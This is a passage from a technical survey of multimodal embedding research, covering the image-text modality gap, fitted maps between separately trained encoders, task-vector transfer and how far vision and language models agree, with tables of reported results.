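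The corrections also helped when the embeddings came from ImageBind. METEOR, another measure of agreement with human captions, rose from 12.6 to 20.0 for video and from 17.3 to 20.1 for sound. For sound, either subtracting the means or adding noise was enough to reach 20.0. In the reverse direction, using both corrections helped an image generator trained only on images produce more realistic pictures from text. Its FID, a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, fell from 29.8 to 19.6.

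### An agent trained on pictures and commanded in words

A model can likewise follow goals given in a different modality from the one it was trained on. In *ZSON*, Majumdar, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot to find the place where a picture was taken and then told it in words what to look for.

At each step, the policy receives the robot's camera view, its previous action and an embedding of the goal. The robot can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees left or right, or stop. During training, the goal is CLIP's embedding of a picture from somewhere in the building, and the robot earns a reward for stopping within a metre of that place and facing the right way. This requires no object labels, so Majumdar and colleagues could generate millions of training episodes in 800 scanned buildings. At test time, the goal is CLIP's text embedding of a word such as "sofa",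 with no correction for the difference between CLIP's image and text embeddings.

| Test | Success, per cent | Comparison method, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Picture goals, Gibson buildings | 36.9 | 29.2 (ZER) |
| Named objects, Gibson | 31.3 | 11.3 (ZER) |
| Named objects, HM3D | 25.5 | 32.8 (OVRL) |
| Named objects, MP3D | 15.3 | 11.1 (CLIP on Wheels) |

ZER also trains on picture goals but learns its own goal embeddings, and a separate network later maps object names to those embeddings. CLIP on Wheels uses CLIP to detect the object and explores by fixed rules. OVRL trained on 40,000 human demonstrations of the actual task and also beat the word-commanded agent on MP3D, scoring 25.3%.

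The drop from 36.9% to 31.3% does not isolate the effect of changing modality, because the two tests used different buildings and different kinds of goal. A picture goal specifies one location, while any sofa satisfies the goal "sofa". Majumdar and colleagues also chose the training checkpoint that was best at finding named objects, so the final agent depended on some feedback from the target task.

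Most of the 20-point lead over ZER came from better training rather than from CLIP's goal embeddings. With the same buildings and the same type of camera encoder as ZER, the agent found 15.3% of named objects. A pretrained camera encoder and more buildings accounted for the rest of the lead. Adding buildings slightly lowered success on the original task, from 37.8% to 36.9%, but raised success with named objects from 24.7% to 31.3%. Success on the original task was therefore a poor guide to how well the behaviour would transfer.

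The agent also responded to combinations of words. It stayed out of the kitchen when told to find a "bathroom sink", but went there when told to find "a sink and a stove". These demonstrations had only five runs per instruction, so they are weak evidence of how often it would succeed.

### Four ways to remove the gap

Early evidence on whether to remove the gap was mixed. Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's embeddings by different amounts and found that accuracy on EuroSAT satellite images was best with a narrower gap (56.5%, up from 54.1%), but accuracy on CIFAR-10 was best with a wider one (90.8%, up from 90.1%). *Two Effects, One Trigger* concludes that other factors usually affect performance more than the gap does.

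Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, show that the effect of removing the gap between image and text embeddings depends on how it is removed and what the embeddings are used for. They pooled image and text embeddings from CLIP and SigLIP models and computed the direction v along which the pooled embeddings varied most. Over 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, v accounted for 94.4 to 99.9% of the squared distance between the image mean and the text mean. This finding is useful because it shows that the direction separating the means, which is always a single direction, is also the main direction of variation. It also stays nearly the same when estimated from different data.

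Write β = z·v for the coordinate of an embedding z along v. The four operations are:

- **Offset subtraction** removes the modality's average β but keeps each item's deviation from it.
- **Projection** removes β entirely, giving z − βv.
- **Projection with rescaling** does the same and then stretches the result back to length 1.
- **Full centring** subtracts the modality's whole mean vector, in all directions, and then rescales.

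Sharma and Saxena tested them on three tasks. Classification compares an image with class sentences. Standard retrieval searches for a caption given an image, or the reverse. Mixed search puts images and texts into one index, where the correct result is always in a different modality from the query. The table gives the average change in points on a scale of 0 to 100, using accuracy for classification, recall for standard retrieval, and the ranking score NDCG@10 for mixed search.

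| Operation | Classification | Standard retrieval | Mixed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset subtraction | −2.1 | −6.9 | +13.2 |
| Projection | −2.1 | −7.1 | +13.5 |
| Projection with rescaling | −9.1 | −14.3 | +12.2 |
| Full centring | +2.5 | −1.4 | +16.9 |

In classification, the offset was subtracted from the image only. The score of class k then changes by −β̄_image·β_k, where β̄_image is the average image coordinate and β_k is the coordinate of the class sentence. This is the multi-class condition from the worked example, with the class sentence as the weight vector. If all class sentences had the same β_k, no prediction would change, but in practice 27% did. Of all the images, 7.8% went from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points despite the many changes.

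Standard retrieval gets worse because items of the same modality also differ along v, and those differences help to rank them. Images and texts lie on opposite sides of zero along v, so a candidate with a large coordinate loses some similarity to the query in the original score. Projection removes this penalty. Rescaling makes retrieval even worse because it stretches these candidates the most.

A correction can undo most of the damage. It multiplies each rescaled similarity by N^γ, where N = √(1 − β²) is the candidate's length before rescaling. Sharma and Saxena derive the exponent from the geometry:

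γ = 1 + |β̄_query| / (|β̄_candidate|·s),

where s is the average similarity of matching pairs after projection and rescaling. This raised recall from 70.7% to 84.4%, compared with 85.1% for the unmodified embeddings. Using one fixed exponent everywhere gave 84.1%, so the formula's main value is in explaining the loss.

In mixed search, the gap can affect the ranking more than meaning does. Suppose the gap coordinates in the dog and cat example were −2 and 2 instead of −1 and 1. The dog text (1, −2) would have a dot product of 3 with the cat text (−1, −2) but −3 with the dog image (1, 2). Without the gap coordinate, the values are −1 and 1, so the dog image ranks first. Across 48 such tests, the unmodified embeddings scored almost exactly zero, partly because the tests count only items of the other modality as correct. Projection scored 21.6 and full centring 24.2, while removing a random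 direction had no effect. On MixBench, whose index also contains documents that combine text and images, the unmodified embeddings scored 45.4, projection 66.1 and full centring 68.9.

Sharma and Saxena also predicted the effects for a model they had not used to develop the theory. They got the sign right for 10 of 12 effects, but only one of seven measured values fell inside its predicted interval. The modalities remained distinguishable in 21 of the 23 combinations even after full centring.

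Their tasks all compare embeddings directly, so the table can't be used to predict how a trained head will respond. Subtracting the means usually helped trained heads in the COCO and captioning experiments.

### Closing the gap to resist noise

Offset subtraction lowered classification accuracy by two points in Sharma and Saxena's work, but Chowers and colleagues narrowed the gap with almost no loss by shifting in a different direction. They first remove from the gap vector every component along which the class sentences vary, then move all the sentences towards the images along what remains. All the sentences have the same coordinate in that direction, so their squared distances to a given image change by the same amount and the nearest sentence stays the nearest.

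Closing the gap between images and texts means that small disturbances change fewer decisions. In the worked example, the texts are at (1, −1) for "dog" and (−1, −1) for "cat", and each image is classified by its nearest text. The boundary is the vertical line at zero, so an image at (−0.1, 1) is classified as a cat. If noise moves the dog text to (1, −0.8), the boundary tilts slightly, and the tilt shifts it more at heights farther from the texts. At the height of the images, it moves to −0.19, so the image is now classified as a dog. If the gap had been closed first, the image would be at (−0.1, −1), where the boundary moves only to 0.01, and it would still be classified as a cat.

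Chowers and colleagues prove this for noise that is equal in all directions and averages to zero over the texts. In their experiments with several CLIP-like models, closing the gap made decisions more stable when they added Gaussian noise or stored the embeddings at low precision. It also improved accuracy when they rephrased the answers to questions about images. The proof doesn't cover rephrasing, which moves text embeddings mostly in directions where texts already vary.

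Stability here means the model gives the same answer with and without noise. A model that gives the same wrong answer both times counts as stable, so this result does not conflict with the mixed effects on accuracy.

Yi and colleagues object to any shifting of the embeddings, because it changes their distribution in arbitrary ways. They propose either rotating one modality's subspace onto the other's or keeping only the dimensions that both use, and they prove that each method can align the pairs perfectly in their idealised model.

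### Training encoders with a smaller gap

Changes to training can also reduce the gap. In *Mitigate the Gap*, Eslami and de Melo (2024) trained CLIP models on 12 million image-caption pairs. In one version, the image and text encoders shared most of their weights. In another, AlignCLIP, they also added a loss that pushes the embeddings of different images apart.

| Model | Average similarity of COCO pairs | ImageNet accuracy, per cent | CIFAR-10 accuracy, per cent |
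|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.47 | 31.4 | 61.5 |
| Shared weights | 0.62 | 32.1 | 56.9 |
| AlignCLIP | 0.67 | 32.8 | 69.3 |

Sharing weights accounted for most of the improvement in alignment but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost five points. The added loss improved alignment much less but raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 12 points. Better alignment alone is therefore unlikely to explain AlignCLIP's higher accuracy.

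*Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations* (Gupta, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) leaves the encoders frozen and trains a small adapter that both modalities share. The adapter ends in a softmax, so each embedding consists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. The distance between the mean image or sound embedding and the mean text embedding fell by 97 to 99% across five retrieval benchmarks.

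Much of that reduction is a change of scale, because softmax embeddings with many dimensions can all lie close together. Gupta and colleagues therefore also measure a relative distance, which is the distance between the means divided by the spread within each modality. On Clotho, a set of captioned sound recordings, adding the softmax to a two-layer adapter cut the raw distance from 0.323 to 0.011, but the relative distance fell only from 0.353 to 0.336. On COCO the relative distance fell substantially, from 0.438 to 0.239, and retrieval was about as good as without the softmax. With a linear adapter, however, the softmax lowered the COCO score for finding captions from 0.644 to 0.593.

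## Fitting a map between encoders trained separately

CLIP's heads can be used on both text and images because its two encoders were trained together. Most pairs of encoders were trained separately, and a head copied from one to the other usually performs at about chance level. Reusing the head requires a *fitted map*, a function that converts the student's embeddings into the teacher's. DINOv2 used CLIP's text-derived classifiers through such a map, but both encoders in that case took images as input. Fitting a map between a text encoder and an image encoder normally requires paired data.

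### Deriving the best rotation

Suppose there are n pairs, with student embeddings s_i and teacher embeddings t_i of equal length, after subtracting each model's mean. The *orthogonal Procrustes problem* is to find the matrix R that minimises

Σ_i ‖R s_i − t_i‖², subject to RᵀR = I.

The constraint lets R rotate and reflect vectors but not stretch them. Expanding the square gives

Σ_i ‖s_i‖² + Σ_i ‖t_i‖² − 2 Σ_i t_i·(R s_i).

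Only the last term depends on R, so the best R maximises Σ_i t_i·(R s_i). This sum equals trace(RᵀM), where M = Σ_i t_i s_iᵀ.

The *singular value decomposition* writes M as U D Vᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and D is diagonal with non-negative entries d_k. With Q = VᵀRᵀU, the trace becomes Σ_k d_k Q_kk. Q is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1 and the sum is at most Σ_k d_k. It reaches that maximum when Q is the identity matrix, which gives

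R = U Vᵀ.

For the four dogs and cats whose student embeddings were rotated by 90 degrees, M has rows (0, 16) and (−4, 0), and R has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). R maps Dog 1's student embedding (−1, 2) to (2, 1), which is the teacher's embedding.

A linear head with weights w and bias b then needs no retraining, because

w·(R s) + b = (Rᵀw)·s + b.

The student's head has the same bias as the teacher's and the weights Rᵀw. In the example, w = (1, 0) becomes (0, 1), so the student's head outputs the second coordinate, which is 2 for both dogs and −2 for both cats. If the embeddings are not centred and have means μ_S and μ_T, the bias becomes b + w·(μ_T − Rμ_S).

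Rᵀw has the same length as w, so the new head is no more sensitive to errors than the old one. The guarantee L·e for copied heads still applies, where e is now the distance remaining between paired embeddings after the rotation.

Each pair constrains R along only one direction, so with 768-dimensional embeddings and 100 pairs, much of R is arbitrary. This is harmless only if the embeddings vary little in the directions the pairs don't cover.

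### How well a rotated head works

In *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers on one encoder's embeddings and ran them on another's. To fit the map, they used roughly as many pairs as the embeddings had dimensions, and they padded the shorter embeddings with zeros when lengths differed. Within each dataset below, all encoders took the same kind of input. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over combinations of encoder and classifier.

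| Dataset | Classifier's own encoder | Other encoder, no map | Orthogonal map | Affine map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 95 | 16 | 93 | 92 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes (images) | 76 | 7 | 71 | 68 |
| TREC (questions) | 87 | 20 | 79 | 82 |
| DBpedia (encyclopaedia entries) | 78 | 7 | 66 | 66 |

An affine map, which can stretch and shear as well as rotate, did no better overall than the orthogonal map. Maiorca and colleagues conclude from this that the encoders differ mostly by a rotation. They also scaled every coordinate to the same variance before applying the orthogonal map and undid the teacher's scaling afterwards, so their complete map was not purely orthogonal. When they instead scaled every embedding to length 1, the orthogonal map still reached 91% on CIFAR-10 but only 60% on DBpedia. Scaling to length 1 removes the information carried by a text embedding's length, such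 as how common its words are.

Maiorca and colleagues also fitted orthogonal maps between text and image encoders, using 2,000 article-picture pairs from N24News, a collection of news articles with pictures. With these maps, classifiers trained on text worked on pictures, and vice versa. Some classifiers trained on pictures were more accurate on converted article text than on pictures. Maiorca and colleagues attribute the strength of the language models to more general training data. A simpler reason may be that an article usually reveals its topic more clearly than its photograph does.

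### Describing inputs by their similarity to anchors

Another way to deal with an unknown rotation is to use a description that rotation does not change. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, choose k reference examples, called *anchors*, and replace an input's embedding z with its cosine similarities to theirs:

r(z) = (cos(z, a_1), …, cos(z, a_k)).

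If Dog 1 and Dog 2 are the anchors, Cat 1 has the coordinates (−0.6, −1) in both the teacher's space and the rotated student's. Across modalities, each anchor is a pair, such as a photograph and its caption. A photograph gets its coordinates from the anchor photographs, and a text gets its coordinates from the anchor captions.

A head has to be trained on these relative coordinates, so an existing head cannot be reused. But once trained, the same head can work with any number of encoders, whatever the length of their embeddings. Training on relative coordinates lowers accuracy slightly. On CIFAR-100, an image classifier's F1 score fell from 68.9 to 66.7 out of 100.

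Moschella and colleagues tested the method between languages, using a separate language model for each. They trained a head on English Amazon reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and used machine-translated reviews as anchors. The head's F1 score was 90 in English, 83 in Spanish, 78 in French and 66 in Japanese. With ordinary embeddings, the scores in the other three languages were between 44 and 54. Anchors from Wikipedia worked almost as well, so the anchors need not resemble the task's data.

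The results were much worse for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A head trained on one vision transformer scored 79 with its own encoder but between 31 and 48 with three others. Maiorca and colleagues also compared direct orthogonal maps with relative coordinates on nine datasets, and the direct maps did better on all of them, for example by 71% to 30% on CIFAR-100. Cosine similarity removes only differences in rotation and scale, and real encoders also differ in other ways. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), a thesis based on the same group's papers, includes a later method that combines invariances to several such differences.

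Norelli, Fumero and colleagues (2022), in *ASIF*, use captioned images as anchors to build something like CLIP without training:

1. Embed the images of all the pairs with an image encoder and the captions with a text encoder.
2. For a new photograph, compute its similarity to every stored image. Keep the 800 highest values, set the rest to zero and raise those kept to the eighth power.
3. Do the same for each class sentence, using the stored captions.
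4. Choose the class whose list of similarities is closest to the photograph's.

The method works to the extent that similar images have similar captions. Dropping the low similarities is essential, because a million slightly similar pairs would otherwise outweigh the few relevant ones.

With 10,000 pairs, this reached 18% on ImageNet, and with 1.6 million it reached 60.9%. But the image encoder in the 60.9% result was trained with ImageNet's labels. A smaller encoder trained without labels reached 53.0%.

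Adding or deleting a pair changes the model immediately. When Norelli and colleagues added 100 pairs from EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, accuracy on that dataset rose from 29.4% to 82.2%. EuroSAT has ten classes, so the added pairs probably worked much like ten labelled examples per class.

### Training the map on millions of pairs

With more pairs, one can train small networks, called *projectors*, on top of both encoders. *From Unimodal to Multimodal* (Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues, 2024) froze DINOv2 and a RoBERTa-based sentence encoder and trained the projectors with CLIP's contrastive loss. The projectors contained 11.5 million of the combined model's 670 million parameters. Training took 400 GPU-hours, compared with more than 20,000 for a CLIP model of similar size.

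The table compares accuracy on ImageNet, using class sentences as the classifier. The encoders differ between methods, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Image-caption pairs | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| ASIF | 10,000 | 18 |
| ASIF | 1.6 million | 60.9 |
| Projectors, captions chosen by class | 6 million | 76.1 |
| Projectors, general captions | 14 million | 54.2 |
| Projectors, both sets | 20 million | 76.3 |
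| CLIP from scratch | 15 million | 31.3 |
| CLIP from scratch | 400 million | 75.3 |

The projectors seem to match CLIP with a twentieth of the data, but they depend on a trained CLIP model and on labelled images from the target datasets. To choose the 6 million pairs, Maniparambil and colleagues took about 3,000 class names from ImageNet and other datasets and averaged CLIP's embeddings of 128 example images per class. They then searched a collection of 400 million pairs for the captions closest to each average. Without the 6 million pairs, accuracy fell by 22 points.

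The general captions did better on another task, finding the right caption for a photograph. They gave 85.3% on the Flickr30k collection, compared with 52.7% for the captions chosen by class. How widely a map can be used therefore depends on the pairs used to fit it.

The map can still extend to new inputs if the text encoder places them close to inputs used in training. Maniparambil and colleagues trained projectors on English captions only, but their multilingual text encoder placed translations close together. With class sentences in Japanese, the combined model reached 43.2% on ImageNet, while OpenAI's CLIP reached 6.6%.

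### Fitting a map without pairs

Without pairs, a method can match the two sets of embeddings only by their shapes. The rectangle of dogs and cats was too symmetrical for this. If Dog 1 were at (3, 1) instead of (2, 1), the shape would have no symmetry and only one rotation or reflection would fit. Real embeddings are irregular enough for this to work in principle, but only if the two encoders arrange the same content in nearly the same shape.

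Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built on this idea with vec2vec. They train networks to translate embeddings so that a second network cannot tell the results from real embeddings. They also use a cycle loss, like the one for attaching DINOv2 to CLIP. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaces this training with a linear map. The method starts from approximate matches between the two sets of embeddings and refines them repeatedly.

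Vec2vec's translations are most accurate between ordinary text encoders and less accurate with CLIP. The CLIP tests use CLIP's embeddings of text, so they do not show that Vec2vec can translate a text encoder's embeddings into an image encoder's without paired examples.

### One map for both halves of two contrastive models

*Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* reports that one orthogonal map is enough to connect two CLIP-like models for both images and text. The study compared OpenAI's CLIP with a CLIP model trained on LAION, a public collection of web images and captions, and with two other image-text models, SigLIP and FLAVA. The map was fitted only on image embeddings. It raised the cosine similarity between the two models' embeddings of the same photograph from near zero to between 0.8 and 0.9, and also made their embeddings of the same sentence much more similar.

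A short calculation shows why this can happen. Let f(x) and g(y) be the first model's embeddings of image x and text y, and f′(x) and g′(y) the second model's. Suppose that both models give every image-text pair the same similarity, and that a linear map A converts the image embeddings, so f′(x) = A f(x). Then

f(x)·g(y) = f′(x)·g′(y) = f(x)·(Aᵀ g′(y)).

If the image embeddings span the whole space, g(y) must equal Aᵀg′(y), so the correct map for text is the inverse of Aᵀ. The paper uses the fact that all the embeddings have length 1 to prove that A must be orthogonal if the images are varied enough. The inverse of Aᵀ is then A itself, so the same map works for images and text.

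The calculation also helps explain why more flexible maps did worse. Unrestricted linear maps and small neural networks fitted the images better than the orthogonal map did, but transferred poorly to text. If a linear map doubles one coordinate of the image embeddings, that coordinate must be halved in the text embeddings to keep the similarities the same. Applying the image map to text doubles it instead, making it four times too large.

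Photographs of 10 to 15 pet breeds were enough to fit a map that worked for other breeds, and a map fitted on pets also worked on Caltech-101, a dataset of varied objects. Someone with a large database of embeddings could therefore switch to a new model without embedding everything again.

The rotation is the same for both modalities, but the means differ, so for text the procedure subtracts the first model's text mean and adds the second's. Estimating those means still requires some text embeddings from both models. Skipping this adjustment lowered the cosine similarities but hardly changed which class an embedding matched.

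The theory behind the shared similarities also assumes that each dataset's images and captions were filtered independently of each other. LAION was instead filtered by how well each caption matched its image, as measured by OpenAI's CLIP. The two CLIP models in the comparison were therefore not completely independent, although this does not explain the results with SigLIP.

### Whether a mapped state changes what a model writes

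A classifier reads an embedding once, whereas a language model passes an internal state through many more layers and then generates text token by token. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) tested whether a good map between internal states also changes what the receiving model writes. All the models were trained separately, but they all took text, so the study didn't test transfer between modalities.

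A small network learned to convert the state halfway through a source model's layers into the corresponding state of a target model. The first test checked, for each of 20 held-out questions, whether the converted state was closer to the target's own state for that question than to its states for the other 19. This would happen by chance 5% of the time.

In the second test, the prompt was just "Answer:". The converted state replaced the target's state at the last position of this prompt, and the target then generated 25 tokens. Cárdenas Piepereit embedded the generated text with the target model and checked whether the nearest of the 20 questions was the source question. The control runs used the converted state of a different question. Each pair of models had 30 trials, with three random seeds for each of ten questions.

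| Source and target | Correct state, per cent | Correct question from text, per cent | Control, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 45 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 50 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 45 | 0.0 | 3.3 |

All three maps identified the right state about equally well, but only one affected the generated text. A fourth map, into the encoder of FLAN-T5, identified states no better than chance and was not used in the second test.

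The positive result comes from seven successful trials out of 30, with a corrected p-value of 0.047. The test treats the trials as independent, but each question was used in three trials, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests. The text also matched the question's topic more often than its answer. A state from "What is the square of 9?" led to a calculation about the area of a triangle, and one from a question about bicycle wheels led to text about how many legs animals have.

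Finding the nearest of 20 states is a fairly easy test, because a converted state can be closer to the right state than to the other 19 and still be far from it. The remaining layers may then amplify the difference. In terms of the earlier guarantee, accurate retrieval does not mean that e is small, and L for half a language model may be very large. Mapping a steering vector, such as one for an emotion, from one model to another could fail for the same reason.

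The maps may not be what caused these failures, since replacing the state at one position halfway through Mistral may have little effect whatever the new state contains. Inserting Mistral's own state for the question would help distinguish the two explanations, but the reported comparison includes only converted states.

The study also gives a reason to be cautious about choosing encoders by CKA, the method Maniparambil and colleagues used. Between the middle layers of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, CKA was about 0.01 for the trained models and 0.81 for randomly initialised ones. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few very large activations in the trained models. The nearest-neighbour score was higher for the trained models, as expected, at 0.18 to 0.30 compared with about 0.05 for the untrained ones.

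### Moving a fine-tuning update

One can convert the change that fine-tuning made to a model's weights instead of converting embeddings every time the model runs. This *task vector* is the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones. In *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) move task vectors between models with two rotations per layer.

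Consider a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, a step of plain gradient descent changes the weights by −η g xᵀ, where η is the learning rate. The task vector T is the sum of these changes. Suppose the target model's inputs are R_in x and its gradients are R_out g. The same update in the target's coordinates is then

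−Σ η (R_out g)(R_in x)ᵀ = R_out T R_inᵀ.

Both rotations come from the Procrustes solution. R_in is fitted on the two models' activations for a small set of examples, and R_out on their gradients.

Son and colleagues tested the method, BiCo, on CLIP image encoders with eight classification tasks. The table shows average accuracy for two encoders of the same size trained on different data, with the rotations fitted to 100 examples per task.

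| Change to the target | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| None | 62.2 |
| Add the task vector unchanged | 54.2 |
| Rotate the input side only | 61.2 |
| Rotate the output side only | 70.5 |
| Rotate both sides | 79.7 |
| Fine-tune the target directly | 92.9 |

Matching the activations alone gave no benefit, even though it made the two models' activations much more similar. The update also has to affect the output directions that matter for the task in the target model.

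With a wider target encoder, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 76.5%, a little over half the gain from fine-tuning directly. Most of the improvement came from digits, satellite images and traffic signs, while the gains for car models and scene types were below one point. With a larger and deeper target, accuracy reached 83.2%. The paper lists the starting average as 70.3%, but its results for the eight tasks average 73.0%, so the gain was about 10 points rather than 13.

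Computing the gradients requires examples of the new task, normally with labels. The main image comparison does not include fine-tuning the target on the same 100 examples, so it is unclear how much the old task vector adds to them. For language models, however, Son and colleagues gave all methods the same number of examples. With 50 examples, a linear classifier on T5-Large was 67.0% accurate with the task vector from T5-3B and 54.7% accurate without it. With 200, the gap shrank to five percentage points.

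BiCo's source and target take the same kind of input. Extending the method to different modalities would not be simple, because it matches activations position by position, stretching one sequence if the lengths differ. Two image encoders can be matched patch by patch on the same photograph, but the fifth word of a caption has no corresponding patch.

In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) take N images and M class sentences and record how fine-tuning changed the similarity of each image to each sentence. This avoids matching internal coordinates, because the result is an N-by-M table whatever the model's architecture or embedding length. The sentences serve as anchors, but the table describes a change in the model rather than a single input.

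The method transfers the change by replacing the target's image embedding z with z + αAz, where the strength α is fixed in advance and the matrix A is fitted by least squares to reproduce the table as closely as possible. For most of the models, A can be merged into the last layer. The transfer requires the unlabelled images and the class names, but not the source's weights.

Park and Cho tested six families of image-text models on eight tasks. Combining two tasks from two different source models raised the target's accuracy by 18.1 points on one task and 11.6 on the other, which was 80% and 74% of the gain from tables measured on the target itself. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a control, fell by about two points. Random tables of the same size lowered accuracy sharply. The method added almost nothing for car models and scene types, where even the target's own tables helped by only about two points.

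Agreement between models was only moderate. Tables for the same task from different models had an average cosine similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.23 for tables for different tasks from the same model. Subtracting a table instead of adding it also worked, and lowered accuracy by 35 points on the chosen task and 4.5 points on CIFAR-100.

Matching such a table resembles distillation because the target learns to reproduce how another model's outputs changed. Ordinary distillation on the same images gained more on the new tasks but lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by 5 to 7 points. Matching the table also worked between audio-text models, but gained only about two points.

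Park and Cho always used sources and targets that took the same modality. In principle, the source could measure its table on sounds and the target could reproduce it on the paired pictures, because the arithmetic requires only that the rows correspond. The method would not work for a model without a text encoder, because such a model cannot compare its inputs with the class sentences.

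## How far separately trained vision and language models agree

A map between two encoders is easier to fit the more similarly they arrange the same content. Huh and colleagues proposed that this similarity increases as models improve. Their *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* holds that networks with different training data, objectives and even modalities converge on one representation of the world. They reason that an image and its caption both record the same scene, and that a model that has to solve more tasks has fewer ways left to represent that scene.

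*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves that if two encoders with k-dimensional embeddings differ only by a rotation, k paired examples are enough to find it, provided the examples' embeddings span the space. Typical encoders would need several hundred to a few thousand captioned images. If the embeddings also differ in content, each pair adds an error to the fit, and averaging out the errors takes more pairs.

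### The original measurement

Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from WIT, a collection of Wikipedia images, and gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models. They then computed the nearest-neighbour score with ten neighbours. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP's image encoders, which had learned from captions, agreed with language models the most, but fine-tuning them on ImageNet's classes reduced the agreement.

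The scores were still low. DINOv2 and OpenLlama-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, scored 0.135 on this test, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. This means they share between one and two neighbours out of ten on average.

### Larger pools and stronger language models

In April 2026, *Back into Plato's Cave* reported that the score for DINOv2 and OpenLlama-3B fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the pool of candidates for the same 1,024 queries grew to 15 million image-caption pairs from LAION. The score for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

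In a small pool, the nearest neighbour of a photographed car may be the only other car, so both models choose it. In a large pool, the models make different but reasonable choices: the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

Models of the same modality did not diverge like this. As the pool grew to a million, the single-neighbour score stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two OpenLlama models and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two DINOv2 models. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with machine-written descriptions of about 500 words raised agreement between images and text but did not stop it from falling as the pool grew. Agreement between text and video, and between text and sound, showed the same pattern in pools of up to 100,000.

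Agreement between images and text stayed stable as the pool grew when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the pool's size. The original test also used about 1% (ten out of 1,024), so it mostly measured agreement on broad categories.

The same study tested 55 language models to see whether newer ones continued the 2024 trend. It fitted a line to the older models and extended it to the newer ones, defined as those that beat Llama-3-70B on at least one benchmark. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU and GSM8K, the line's R² for the newer models was between −1.75 and −0.58, which means it predicted agreement worse than a constant would have. On HellaSwag and text prediction, the trend partly continued, with R² values of 0.30 and 0.49.

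The study gave language models machine-written descriptions of ImageNet photographs and compared them with vision models using CKA, which mostly reflects the few directions in which embeddings vary most, and RSA, the rank correlation between two models' lists of pairwise distances. Agreement between vision and language models was 83 to 92% as high as agreement between vision models on CKA, but only 51 to 58% as high on RSA. Lengthening the descriptions stopped improving agreement at 100 to 250 words. RSA was 0.75 with only the three strongest directions of each representation and 0.55 with all directions.

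The paper concludes that vision and language models share coarse categories but organise the details differently, which its ratios support only partly. Within a single ImageNet class, RSA between vision and language models was 77 to 85% of RSA between vision models. For class averages, it was about 84% (0.79, against 0.94 for the least similar vision pair). The shortfall was therefore hardly larger within classes than between them, and it was largest when all the images were ranked together.

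### Better captions

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues at Helmholtz Munich came to a more favourable conclusion in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026). They compared 21 text-generating language models with DINOv3, again using 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours. The table shows how strongly the language models' accuracy on MMLU correlated with their agreement with DINOv3.

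| Captions | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M, short and machine-written | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| WIT, short and noisy | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| DOCCI, long and written by people | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| DOCCI, shortened to a tenth | 0.59 | 0.005 |

Herbst and colleagues conclude that the trend persists when captions are clean and informative. The shortened DOCCI captions still gave a clear correlation, so caption length alone does not explain the trend. With only 21 models, though, the difference between 0.46 and 0.66 could easily be due to chance. The correlation with ARC, a test of school science, was 0.73, but the correlation with GSM8K was not significant.

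Agreement was also higher with better captions. On COCO and DOCCI, the best pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. These pairs scored higher than CLIP's image and text encoders. However, a head copied from one model in a pair to the other would still need a fitted map between their representations.

On WIT, most of the agreement remained when the researchers reduced the language models' embeddings from between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions to about 100. A map that only had to match those 100 dimensions could need far fewer pairs than one that had to match them all. The best layers for this were late, but never the last.

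### Analogies that text has and images lack

Gideoni and colleagues asked in October whether a linear map between vision and language can exist. They represented each concept by one vector per model. In a vision model, that vector is the average embedding of several pictures of the concept. The analogy "A is to B as C is to D" holds if v_A − v_B = v_C − v_D, as in "king is to queen as man is to woman".

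Sharing the same analogies does not guarantee a linear map between two models. In one example, the first model represents four concepts as single numbers and the second represents them as points in a plane.

| Concept | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 1) |
| B | 2 | (2, 1) |
| C | 3 | (3, 2) |
| D | 4 | (4, 2) |

The analogy holds in both models because B − A equals D − C in each column. But in the first model D is four times A, so a linear map that sends A to (1, 1) would send D to (4, 4). In the second model D is (4, 2). The second coordinate represents information that the first model lacks, such as the lighting in a picture.

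Their theorem gives the exact condition. A linear map T with T(v_i) = w_i for every concept i exists if and only if every linear relation among the v_i also holds among the w_i:

Σ a_i v_i = 0 implies Σ a_i w_i = 0.

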